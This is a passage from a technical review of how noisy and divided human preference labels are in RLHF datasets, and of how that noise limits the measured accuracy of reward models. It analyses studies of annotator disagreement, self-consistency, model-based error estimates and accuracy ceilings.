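People can also agree about what each response contains and still want different things from it. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could apply their own reading consistently and still disagree with the others. Among the pairs that divided Yeh and colleagues' annotators, 29 percent involved different criteria of this kind and 28 percent involved questions with no general answer, such as where to travel. In another 37 percent, the annotators noticed the same flaws but disagreed about how serious they were.

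*Diverging Preferences* has the most detailed breakdown of causes. It sorts the causes of opposed preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
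| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
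| Errors | Mistakes or nonsense in a response | 14% | 24% |

Differences in response length are the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one example, the question was whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One model's response was 356 words on the factors to consider, and another's was 53. Neither response is wrong, and annotators could plausibly prefer either.

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error, but their table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Its "errors" are mistakes in the responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently, and no category covers an annotator's own slips. The researchers also inferred the causes from the texts, so they could see that one response was much longer but not whether the length caused the disagreement. They sorted only disputed pairs,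 so it is unclear whether large differences in length are any rarer on pairs where everyone agrees. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

Evidence from a related task also suggests that people differ in settled ways. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let annotators choose several labels when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They chose just one in 83 percent of responses, so most of the variation was between people who each gave a definite answer. This doesn't prove that their differences are settled, because the same person could give a different definite answer a week later.

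### Errors that annotators share

Annotators who share a bias can agree even when the options are identical. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment where people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Suppose annotators compare two identical responses and pick the one on the right 80 percent of the time. If everyone sees them in the same order, two annotators agree 68 percent of the time. Shuffling the order separately for each annotator lowers agreement to 50 percent, which reveals that the extra agreement came from position.

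Shuffling the order of responses doesn't help when the bias concerns their content. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Suppose 90 percent of annotators prefer a response with an invented link to one without. Two annotators would then agree on 82 percent of such pairs, which looks excellent. Only 10 percent of the labels would be wrong if the majority preference counts as correct, but 90 percent would be wrong by the standard of someone who clicks the links.

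Automated labels can share errors even more completely. Wu notes that correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed which response the ratings favoured in nearly half of all examples. Running the faulty code twice would have produced perfect agreement, and the bug went unnoticed for months after release.

### How often people agree with themselves

Asking the same person twice separates lasting differences between people from everything else. For a given pair, let q be the chance that one annotator picks response A each time they see it. If all annotators have the same q, another person's answer is no more likely to differ from yours than your own second answer. If they have different values of q, people agree with themselves more often than with each other. With c for repeat consistency and a for the agreement rate, the gap is

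$$c - a = 2\,E[\mathrm{Var}(q)]$$

where the variance is taken across annotators and the average across pairs. So if people agree with themselves hardly more than with others, stable tastes explain little of the disagreement. Most of it comes from slips and close calls, and a reward model tailored to each person would gain little.

Few studies have measured how consistently annotators judge the same preference pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. One response in each pair was written with access to stored facts about the participant, and the other was written without it. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

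| Strength of the original preference | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | ±18 |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | ±13 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | ±11 |

If every pair were equally hard, 68 percent would mean that people depart from their own usual choice one time in five. The intervals in the table are wide, and the real ones are probably wider because the 75 judgements come from only ten people. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but its margin of error is about 22 points.

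The rate may also understate people's consistency, because participants could answer "about the same" and the study appears to count that as a failure to repeat the original choice. In the main data, 18 percent of judgements were ties. If ties were as common in the repeat session, only 14 percent of the answers reversed the original choice, and people who had a preference both times chose the same response 83 percent of the time.

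Comparing the 68 percent with the 62 to 72 percent at which two different people agree in other datasets doesn't show that stable tastes hardly matter, because nobody else judged these participants' pairs, and the researchers had selected the pairs for large differences. Dsouza and Kovatchev's study comes closer to a proper comparison. Its annotators matched their own answers hardly more often than other people's, but each person's two answers came from different formats, so the result is only a reason to doubt that stable tastes dominate.

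*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports the opposite pattern for similarity ratings. Annotators were highly consistent when they saw the same pair again after a long delay with the order reversed, yet two annotators' ratings of similarity in meaning correlated at only 0.445. The annotators seem to have applied stable but different standards. They were rating similarity rather than preference, so the result shows only that such differences can be large.

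People may also hold many preferences loosely. Wu had 50 participants each choose between responses for 20 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Four times, the page asking them to explain their choice showed the response they had rejected and labeled it as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't object in 91 percent of these cases (86 to 94). One person who had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star then praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

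The experiment is a reason to trust written explanations less, including those that Yeh and colleagues used to sort disagreements by cause. It doesn't show that people would have chosen differently if asked again. The page displayed only one response, so participants had to remember an unfamiliar text to notice a swap, and 40 percent of them showed some awareness of the swaps.

### Similar prompts, different scores

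Since few datasets contain planned repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in PRISM, whose participants scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. They then paired prompts judged by the same person if the similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the differences within a person. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7 percent in PluriHarms.

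Small differences between similar prompts may justify some of the different scores, but they can't be the main cause of the inconsistency in PRISM. When the researchers changed the similarity cutoff, the inconsistent share stayed at 54 to 55 percent, whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical.

But the median of 56.4 percent doesn't measure how often people contradict themselves, because PRISM's participants were scoring responses, and two responses to the same prompt can deserve different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues looked more closely at 136 inconsistent pairs and found that 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. Those 136 came from a pool of 683 pairs, an inconsistency rate of 20 percent, so the median probably comes from the much larger pool that the researchers used to test the cutoffs.

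The objection is even stronger for PluriHarms. The analysis covers only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different scores for four of them. One of these four pairs contrasts a question about how a school records grades with a question about which personal details it keeps. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, about 29 percent of score differences exceeded 15 points and 17 percent exceeded 30. Roughly two thirds of the 240 inconsistencies therefore came from prompts that people had some reason to score differently.

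The best evidence is 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave different scores to the same response from the same model. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning scores with no preference behind them, and another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, depending on what comes to mind. For instance, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

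Such cases clearly happen, but we can't calculate a repeat consistency rate from them because the study doesn't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. An annotator's scores can also change without changing which response they prefer. For example, someone who becomes stricter during a session may score both responses 30 points lower and still prefer the same one.

### Is disagreement noise?

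*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. *Diverging Preferences* makes a similar case for preference data. If people disagree because they want different things, a majority vote discards information about those differences. Standard reward models also strongly favour one response when people have no clear preference. On MultiPref, a public model called Skywork-Reward gave the response it scored higher an average 84 percent chance of winning when annotators agreed, and 76 percent on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

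The argument for calling it noise is that a reward model that gives each response one score, whoever the user is, has to rank one response above the other. If 60 percent of people prefer a concise answer and 40 percent a long one, the model fits the labels best by scoring the concise one about 0.4 points higher, which correctly predicts that 60 percent will prefer it. Four labels in ten will still go against that ranking. The people who gave them may be sincere, but because the scores don't depend on who is judging, their labels affect the model just as random errors would.

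*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a model to predict the probability of each score from 1 to 9. When opinion is divided, the prediction can have two peaks, which a single score can't represent. But to rank responses, the model averages the prediction into one number, which loses the two peaks.

Whether a disagreement is noise depends on the information the model receives. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives its model stored facts about the user, which could make a preference for long answers predictable. Without such facts, it is fair to describe the labels' effect on training as noise, though this doesn't mean the annotators were careless.

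Removing inconsistent annotators to reduce noise is harder to defend. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half, and leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that unstable answers distort the results. But their measure compares how much a person's scores vary within a topic with how much they vary overall, so someone who separates mild from serious prompts on the same topic looks less consistent than someone who rates them all alike. The filter may be removing people who are more permissive or who draw finer distinctions.

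### Telling slips from opposed tastes

Different datasets can have the same 70 percent agreement rate. If all annotators have the same preference on every pair, but each label has an 18.4 percent chance of being a slip, two annotators agree 70 percent of the time (0.816² + 0.184²). Agreement is also 70 percent if nobody slips and annotators are unanimous on 40 percent of pairs, but on the other 60 percent half the annotators always prefer the longer response and half always prefer the shorter. It is still 70 percent if the responses in those 60 percent of pairs are equally good and each annotator picks one at random.

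Extra labels of the right kind can distinguish these cases:

| Cause of the disagreement | One annotator asked twice | Ten annotators per pair | Two particular annotators over many pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 70% agreement | About 8 to 2 on every pair | 70% agreement |
| Close calls | 70% agreement | Unanimous on 40% of pairs, about 5 to 5 on the rest | 70% agreement |
| Two groups with opposed tastes | 100% agreement | Unanimous on 40% of pairs, about 5 to 5 on the rest | 100% within a group, 40% across groups |

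Ten labels per pair can distinguish slips from close calls, but not close calls from opposed tastes. Having the same annotators label a pair again can make that second distinction, if enough time passes for them to forget their first answer. Recording who gave each label also works, because annotators with the same taste will agree unusually often. The limit Saravanan and colleagues proved applies only to single, anonymous choices, so a dataset publisher can avoid it by including an anonymized ID for each annotator.

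Real datasets mix all three causes, so the differences will be smaller than in the table. If annotators agree with each other 70 percent of the time and with their own earlier labels 80 percent of the time, a study needs about 390 pairs relabeled by the same person and 390 labeled by a second person for a 90 percent chance of detecting the gap. With 75 of each, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points.

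An error that all the annotators share can't be detected from any of these labels. Suppose that in the dataset with slips, all annotators also mistakenly prefer the worse response on a fifth of the pairs. Every figure in the table's first row stays the same, but the share of labels that favour the better response falls from 82 to 69 percent. Detecting this requires checking the responses against evidence that the annotators didn't use.

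## Error rates estimated by models from single-labelled data

Estimating an error rate from agreement requires at least two judgements of the same pair, and most datasets have only one. Some researchers therefore train a model on the labels and count how many labels differ from its predictions. For Anthropic's data, several such estimates are about 25 percent, almost the same as the 24.5 percent derived from human agreement by assuming that researchers and crowdworkers err equally often. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model's prediction can also differ from a correct label.

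### Counting the labels a reward model contradicts

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, 2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, shuffling the training order each time. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the ten differences. The average was below zero on about 25 percent of the training pairs, even though the models had been trained on those labels.

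Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used the same approach with one reward model per dataset. The models contradicted 25 percent of Anthropic's 161,000 training labels and 20 percent of the 93,000 in OpenAI's summarization data.

Both teams counted how often their models' predictions differed from the labels in the training data, so the result depends on how long they trained the models. If a model had memorized every label, the count would be zero, however many labels were wrong.

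Held-out labels avoid this problem. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) compared a separate public reward model with the labels on 8,000 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, and the model contradicted 22.9 percent of them. They call these pairs "clean", meaning only that they hadn't reversed any of the labels themselves. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels, so the 22.9 percent is disagreement between two automated judges. If both judges were equally accurate and their errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, each would be wrong on about 13 percent of pairs.

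### How many correct labels a good model contradicts

Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 labels go against the majority preference, and a reward model favours the majority's response on 85 percent of both the correctly and the incorrectly labelled pairs. The model contradicts 1,275 of the wrong labels and, because it is wrong on 15 percent of the correctly labelled pairs, 1,275 of the 8,500 correct labels. It therefore contradicts 25.5 percent of all labels, although only 15 percent are wrong, and half of the labels it contradicts are correct.

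In general, if the model is right with probability m and the label error rate is e, the share of labels it contradicts is

$$R = m\,e + (1-m)(1-e)$$

and solving for the error rate gives

$$e = \frac{R - (1-m)}{2m - 1}$$

The published counts therefore imply very different error rates depending on how accurate the model is:

| Model's accuracy | Anthropic (25% contradicted) | Summaries (20% contradicted) | UltraFeedback (22.9% contradicted) |
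|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.3% | 0% | 4.8% |
| 85% | 14.3% | 7.1% | 11.3% |
| 90% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 16.1% |
| 95% | 22.2% | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 100% | 25% | 20% | 22.9% |

Nobody knows which row is right, because measuring the model's accuracy would require labels without errors. The table also assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. This is certainly false for the counts on training data, because the model has learned some of the wrong labels and its predictions now match them. The true error rate could then be higher than the table suggests.

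Close pairs break the assumption in another way. In one of Anthropic's conversations, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program they want. Wang and colleagues found an average score difference of 0.0027 on this pair, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the ten models, so a slightly different training run could have put this label among the contradicted ones.

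If annotators were evenly split on half of all pairs and the other half had an obvious winner, a model that learned everything there was to learn would contradict about 25 percent of the labels. The label error rate would also be about 25 percent, so the model's estimate of the number of errors would be right, but which labels it contradicted would be a matter of chance.

A contradicted label can also come from a sincere minority taste, which counts as an error against the majority preference but isn't a mistake.

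### Are the contradicted labels really wrong?

Wang and colleagues checked their count by sorting held-out pairs by the score difference and having GPT-4 label them. GPT-4's label matched the original on 16.4 percent of the 500 pairs where the models' scores most strongly contradicted the original label, 54.4 percent of pairs where the difference was near zero, and 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs where the scores most strongly supported the original label.

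The strongest contradictions are therefore probably mostly errors, but the weaker ones are much less certain. If agreement rises steadily between the first two figures, GPT-4 would agree with the human label on about 35 percent of all contradicted pairs, and both GPT-4 and the reward models would contradict only about 16 percent of the dataset's labels. Even that could overstate the share of wrong labels, since GPT-4 and the reward models may share preferences that annotators don't.

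Wang and colleagues also trained new reward models only on the most contradicted labels, and these models did worse than chance on held-out data. This is weaker evidence of labelling errors than it seems, because a model trained on labels chosen for going against the general pattern will learn the opposite pattern, whether those labels are slips, minority tastes or correct labels on unusual pairs.

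Xu and colleagues tested their count by reversing all the contradicted labels and training a language model on each version of the data. An AI judge compared each trained model with the starting model. Reversing the labels raised the win rate from 51.0 to 55.7 percent on Anthropic's data and from 59.4 to 60.2 percent on summaries. Xu and colleagues infer that the reversal corrected more labels than it spoiled. With about 4,000 test prompts, the gain on summaries is within sampling error. The gain on Anthropic's data is larger, but it supports only the claim that more than half of the contradicted labels were wrong. That would put the error rate above about 12.5 percent, but it doesn't establish a rate of 25 percent.

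### The contamination estimate in Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, estimate the error rate from how a model's confidence varies across labels. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model gives each label a confidence s between 0 and 1. It is high if training raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Their version, Hölder-DPO, reaches an estimate in three steps:

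1. They train the model with a loss that multiplies each label's influence by s^γ. At their default setting, γ = 2, a label with a confidence of 0.9 keeps 81 percent of its influence and a label with a confidence of 0.1 keeps 1 percent. The model therefore learns little from labels that contradict what it has already learned.
2. They calculate the trained model's confidence in every label.
3. They combine averages of these confidences into an estimate of the share of wrong labels.

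With E for the average over all labels, their formula simplifies to

$$\hat{\epsilon} = 1 - \frac{E[s]\,E[s^{\gamma}]}{E[s^{1+\gamma}]}$$

If the model has a confidence of 0.95 in three quarters of the labels and almost zero in the rest, the estimated error rate is 25 percent. The method is designed for this situation, and Fujisawa and colleagues explicitly assume that wrong labels get a confidence near zero.

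The formula doesn't separate wrong labels from other causes of varying confidence. Suppose every label is correct, but the model's confidence in the label is 0.9 for the easy half of the pairs and 0.5 for the hard half. The estimated error rate is then 13 percent.

The estimate can also be too low. Suppose annotators split 75 to 25 on every pair, and the model has learned this exactly. Its confidence is 0.75 in the majority labels and 0.25 in the minority labels, and the estimate is 15 percent when the true error rate is 25 percent. A model that has learned nothing has a confidence of 0.5 in every label, which gives an estimate of zero for any dataset.

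Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method by reversing a known share of labels. On pairs of generated film reviews, the estimates were accurate up to 20 percent noise and then levelled off. With 40 percent of labels reversed, the estimate depended heavily on γ:

| γ | Estimate when 40% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% |
| 2 (default) | 23.7% |
| 4 | 30.8% |
| 6 | 41.2% |
| 8 | 43.8% |

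The estimates were nearly perfect on a revised version of Anthropic's data. But GPT-4 had written the preferred responses in that version, so the better response was probably much easier to recognize than in the original. The researchers had also removed pairs with a small difference in quality from the film-review test.

Fujisawa and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 25 percent for Anthropic's original data, the highest of the three datasets they examined. This could be too low, because they used the default setting, which had given nearly the same figure for film reviews when the true rate was 40 percent. It could also be too high, because the data has many close pairs. When they read the suspect examples, they often found requests that a model should refuse, with two responses that both gave the information. Many of these labels are probably forced choices of the kind Yeh and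 colleagues had found in this data, rather than mistakes.

### Estimates from 1 to 48 percent

Pan and colleagues report a much wider range, from 1.4 percent for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, to 47.8 percent for SHP, a collection of Reddit replies ranked by users' votes. They estimated these rates with Cleanlab, an existing tool for finding label errors, and used them as an input to the optimal transport method in the paper's title.

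Cleanlab compares each label with a classifier's predicted probabilities. In its standard form, it flags a label if the classifier is confident that the other label is right. The threshold for "confident" is the classifier's average confidence on examples that already carry that other label. Pan and colleagues divide the number of flagged examples by the total:

| Dataset | Examples | Flagged | Estimated error rate |
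|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
| Anthropic | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

The examples are single responses rather than pairs. For the datasets with scores, Pan and colleagues label a response positive if its score is above a threshold and negative otherwise. Anthropic's data has no scores, and its 321,600 examples are about twice the number of pairs Xu and colleagues report. So the classifier apparently had to tell whether a response was "chosen" or "rejected" without seeing the other response in the pair.

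That task produces apparent errors even when every annotator is right. In a random pair of responses, both are below the median quality a quarter of the time, so a quarter of the chosen responses are below it even if annotators always pick the better one. Likewise, a quarter of the rejected responses are above it. A classifier given the exact quality of every response, which labelled those above the median "chosen" and the rest "rejected", would disagree with 25 percent of the labels even though every choice was correct. The 39 percent for Anthropic is therefore not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong.

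The SHP figure may mostly reflect a weak classifier. A classifier that has learned nothing puts both probabilities near 50 percent, so Cleanlab flags labels based on tiny differences. Cleanlab would then flag about half of the labels even if all were correct.

The low estimates are also hard to interpret for other reasons. Pan and colleagues' test errors imply that only about a tenth of HelpSteer's responses fell on one side of the threshold, so giving every response the more common label would contradict only about 10 percent of the labels. That makes the 3.6 percent estimate less impressive. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the classifier had to predict how severe the harm in a response was, which is often obvious from the text. Neither task involves choosing the better of two similar responses.

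### Comparison with human agreement

The table puts the estimates beside the error rates derived from agreement between people. Only two of the datasets have both.

| Dataset | Model-based figure | Derived from human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% of training labels contradicted (Wang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues) | 24.5% if researchers and crowdworkers err equally often; 37% if researchers never err |
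| Anthropic | About 25% (Fujisawa and colleagues) | Same |
| OpenAI summaries | 20% of training labels contradicted (Xu and colleagues) | 17% to 28%; about 17.5% to 20% from the comparison with a majority of three |
| UltraFeedback | 22.9% of held-out labels contradicted (Cho and colleagues) | None, because GPT-4 gave the labels |

All three figures for Anthropic's data come from models trained on the same labels, so they don't independently confirm each other. If 24.5 percent of those labels were wrong and a model with 85 percent accuracy made independent errors, its predictions would differ from 32 percent of the labels. For them to differ from only 25 percent, the model would have to be almost perfect or to have learned some of the wrong labels. The second explanation is more plausible, and if so, the close match comes partly from two errors that cancel out.

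The match for summaries has the same weakness. With independent errors, a count of 20 percent implies a 17.5 percent error rate only if the model is right on about 96 percent of pairs. Still, both methods find fewer errors in the summaries than in Anthropic's data. That ranking is easier to trust than either percentage, although summaries may be easier for a model to judge.

For UltraFeedback, the two model-based figures differ almost fourfold. Pan and colleagues flagged 6.1 percent of single responses, while the reward model used by Cho and colleagues disagreed with the labels on 22.9 percent of pairs. A model may easily give both responses in a pair high scores and still disagree with GPT-4 about which is better.

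## How accurate a reward model can be on noisy labels

The accuracy ceiling of a test set is the highest score any reward model could reach on its labels. For most preference data, this ceiling is higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other. Many researchers assume the two are equal, which makes reward models look closer to the ceiling than they are. For example, the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

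### Why a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

The highest accuracy a reward model can reach against single labels is 1 − e, where e is the label error rate. A perfect model, which always picks the majority preference, reaches this ceiling. Two annotators agree with each other less often than that because either of them can go against the majority. If annotators do so on a random 16.4 percent of pairs, two of them agree 72.6 percent of the time, but a perfect model matches 83.6 percent of their labels.

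An agreement rate a only limits the label error rate to a range, so the ceiling is also a range:

$$a \;\le\; 1-e \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

A reward model's maximum accuracy on the noisy labels is between 72.6 and 83.6 percent if annotators agree 72.6 percent of the time, and between 63 and 75.5 percent if they agree 63 percent of the time. The maximum is at the top of the range if errors are equally likely on every pair, and at the bottom if annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair.

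*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes two pairs from OpenAI's summarization data that each had 22 votes. Annotators split 11 to 11 on two summaries of a question about a road trip, and all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man. If half of a test set were like the first pair and half like the second, a model could match at most 75 percent of single labels on average, and two annotators would also agree 75 percent of the time. The ceiling on a model's accuracy equals the human agreement rate only when every pair is either evenly split or unanimous, and is higher otherwise.

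*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested the claim by simulation. Two simulated annotators sorted examples into two classes at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number. Each labelled half of the 1,000 training examples and all of the 100 test examples. Over 100 runs, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while a simple model trained on their labels had a kappa of about 0.35 with them. The formulas for agreement and label error predict 0.17 and 0.35 for this setup, so the model did about as well as any model could.

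In further simulations, the model still beat human agreement in many cases where annotators had different thresholds. It could fall short when annotators used information the model lacked. The same could happen to a reward model that can't check facts if its annotators do check them.

Agreement between annotators helps predict how well a model will do, with a correlation of 0.48 across the first set of runs. In the Twitter study, the classifiers for Albanian and Spanish barely beat chance, and annotator agreement was about as low. This fits the idea that agreement limits how well a model can do, but the same pattern would appear if poor labels had lowered both figures.

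Mistaking annotator agreement for the upper limit on model performance can lead to costly data collection. Richie and colleagues describe a team that collected a new word-similarity dataset partly because models had reached the level of human agreement on the old ones. They also cite a 2017 review that had already found 20 systems scoring above annotator agreement.

A model can beat human agreement without being better than people at judging responses. If errors are equally likely on every pair, such a model predicts the majority preference better than a single annotator does, but so would a vote among several annotators. The model also inherits any bias that most annotators share. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes how often annotators agree, which researchers can observe, from how often each annotator is right by the standard of an all-knowing judge, which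 they can't.

### How much room published reward models have left

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT's reward models had learned preferences that other annotators shared. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn and using three random seeds. The models matched 69.6 percent (±0.9) of the labels from the left-out group and 72.4 percent (±0.4) of those from annotators whose labels they had trained on.

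The second figure is almost exactly the 72.6 percent at which the screened annotators agreed with each other. Under the usual rule, these models had nothing left to learn. But the ceiling could be as high as 83.6 percent, and the same score means very different things at the two ends of the range. If annotators were either unanimous or evenly split, the models were right on more than 99 percent of the unanimous pairs. If errors were equally likely on every pair, rearranging the formula for contradicted labels gives the models' true accuracy:

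$$m = \frac{s-e}{1-2e}$$

Here s is the share of labels the model matches, and m is the share of pairs on which it picks the majority preference. A score of 72.4 percent then means the models picked the majority preference 83.3 percent of the time, about as often as a single annotator. The comparison of single labels with a vote of three on OpenAI's summarization data pointed towards this end of the range, so InstructGPT's reward models could probably have improved by several points.

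The 2.8-point (±1.0) drop on new annotators suggests that the models had learned something specific to the annotators who labeled their training data. The drop is small, and it could also arise if the groups judged different kinds of prompts.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this correction for AI judges, which may accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. It also shows that the correction widens the margin of error. When the two error rates are equal, the correction divides the margin by 1 − 2e, which roughly doubles it at an error rate of 24.5 percent. Noisy test labels shrink differences between models by the same factor, so at that error rate a reward model that improves by 5 points at predicting the majority preference gains only about 2.5 points on the test.

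For Anthropic's data, the ceiling is 63 to 75.5 percent if researchers and crowdworkers count as one pool. The largest reward model that Bai and colleagues trained agreed most with the crowdworkers, but it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. If everyone's errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, the model predicts the shared majority preference slightly better than one crowdworker does, but still far from perfectly.

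The more recent reward models from Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues seem to have almost no room to become more accurate, but their accuracy figures come from training labels.

| Reward models | Labels they were compared with | Labels matched | Ceiling | Room left (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Annotators they had trained on | 72.4% | 72.6–83.6% | 0.2–11.2 |
| InstructGPT | Annotators left out of training | 69.6% | 72.6–83.6% | 3.0–14.0 |
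| Xu and colleagues, OpenAI summaries | Training labels | 80% | 80–82.5% | 0–2.5 |
| Wang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues, Anthropic's data | Training labels | 75% | 63–75.5% | At most 0.5 |

The ceiling for summaries has a narrower range because it uses the 17.5 to 20 percent error rate from the comparison with a vote of three. The last two rows probably understate how much those models could improve, because the models had trained on the same labels.

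If a model scores above the upper limit on held-out labels, the test pairs may have leaked into the training data, or the sample of repeated labels used to measure agreement may have been harder than the test set. A model could also exceed the limit by picking up clues about who gave the label, because the limit applies only to a model with no information about the annotator. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the prompts in their own conversations, so a model might learn that people who write in a certain way prefer short answers.

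### How the ceiling moves with the test label

A model can score higher on a test set labelled by majority vote, because the labels have fewer errors. If each annotator errs independently on 16.4 percent of pairs, a majority vote of three is wrong on 7.2 percent. This raises the accuracy ceiling from 83.6 to about 93 percent for the same model and pairs. The lower limit stays the same, because voting can't settle evenly split pairs.

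| Agreement between two annotators | Ceiling against single labels | Ceiling against a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63–75.5% | 63–84.9% |
| 72.6% | 72.6–83.6% | 72.6–92.8% |
| 77.3% | 77.3–86.9% | 77.3–95.3% |

The highest accuracy a reward model can reach also depends on the pairs. It is 65 to 77 percent for the summaries on which OpenAI's researchers agreed least (65 percent of the time), and 80 to 89 percent for those on which they agreed most (80 percent). A score of 75 percent could therefore be near the limit for the hard pairs but mediocre for the easy ones.

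Researchers often compare how well a model predicts a majority vote with how well one person does. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare images from four AI systems. Their trained model reached 61.1 percent accuracy. A single designer matched the majority 74.1 percent of the time, which *TASTE* calls the "single-rater ceiling", but a model could in principle do better.

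The 74.1 percent may also overstate how often a designer agrees with the others. If each designer's own vote counted towards the majority, designers choosing at random would have matched it 69 percent of the time. The designers' rankings for overall preference had a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.19, which fits 74.1 percent much better if their own votes counted. In that case, and if errors were equally likely on every pair, a sixth designer would match the panel about 62 percent of the time, hardly more than the model did, and a perfect model would match it about 83 percent of the time. The model would then be about as accurate as a single designer, with much room to improve, whereas the published comparison suggests that it is much less accurate than a designer and approaching the highest accuracy possible.

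### Benchmarks with checked answers

Reward models commonly score above 90 percent on benchmarks where someone has checked which answer is right. If a maths problem has one correct answer, the label doesn't depend on taste. With 2 percent of labels wrong, the accuracy ceiling is 98 percent, no matter how often people would disagree when judging the responses by eye.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 automated judges on several such benchmarks. JEV is a commercial service that returns a verdict with probabilities instead of text. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, with labels from mixed sources. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognize the correct answer to hard questions in fields such as maths and coding. HaluEval tests whether a judge can tell if the supplied evidence supports an answer.

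| Judge | RewardBench (1,500 pairs) | JudgeBench (350 pairs) | HaluEval (3,000 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% | 88.4% |
| JEV | 92.5% | 78.6% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (a reward model) | 94.0% | 71.1% | – |
| PairRM (an older ranking model) | 65.5% | 54.3% | – |

On JudgeBench, two judges scored 93.1 percent, so wrong labels can't be the main reason Skywork-Reward-V2 scored only 71.1 percent. On a dataset of ordinary human preferences, the same score could be close to the highest that noisy labels allow.

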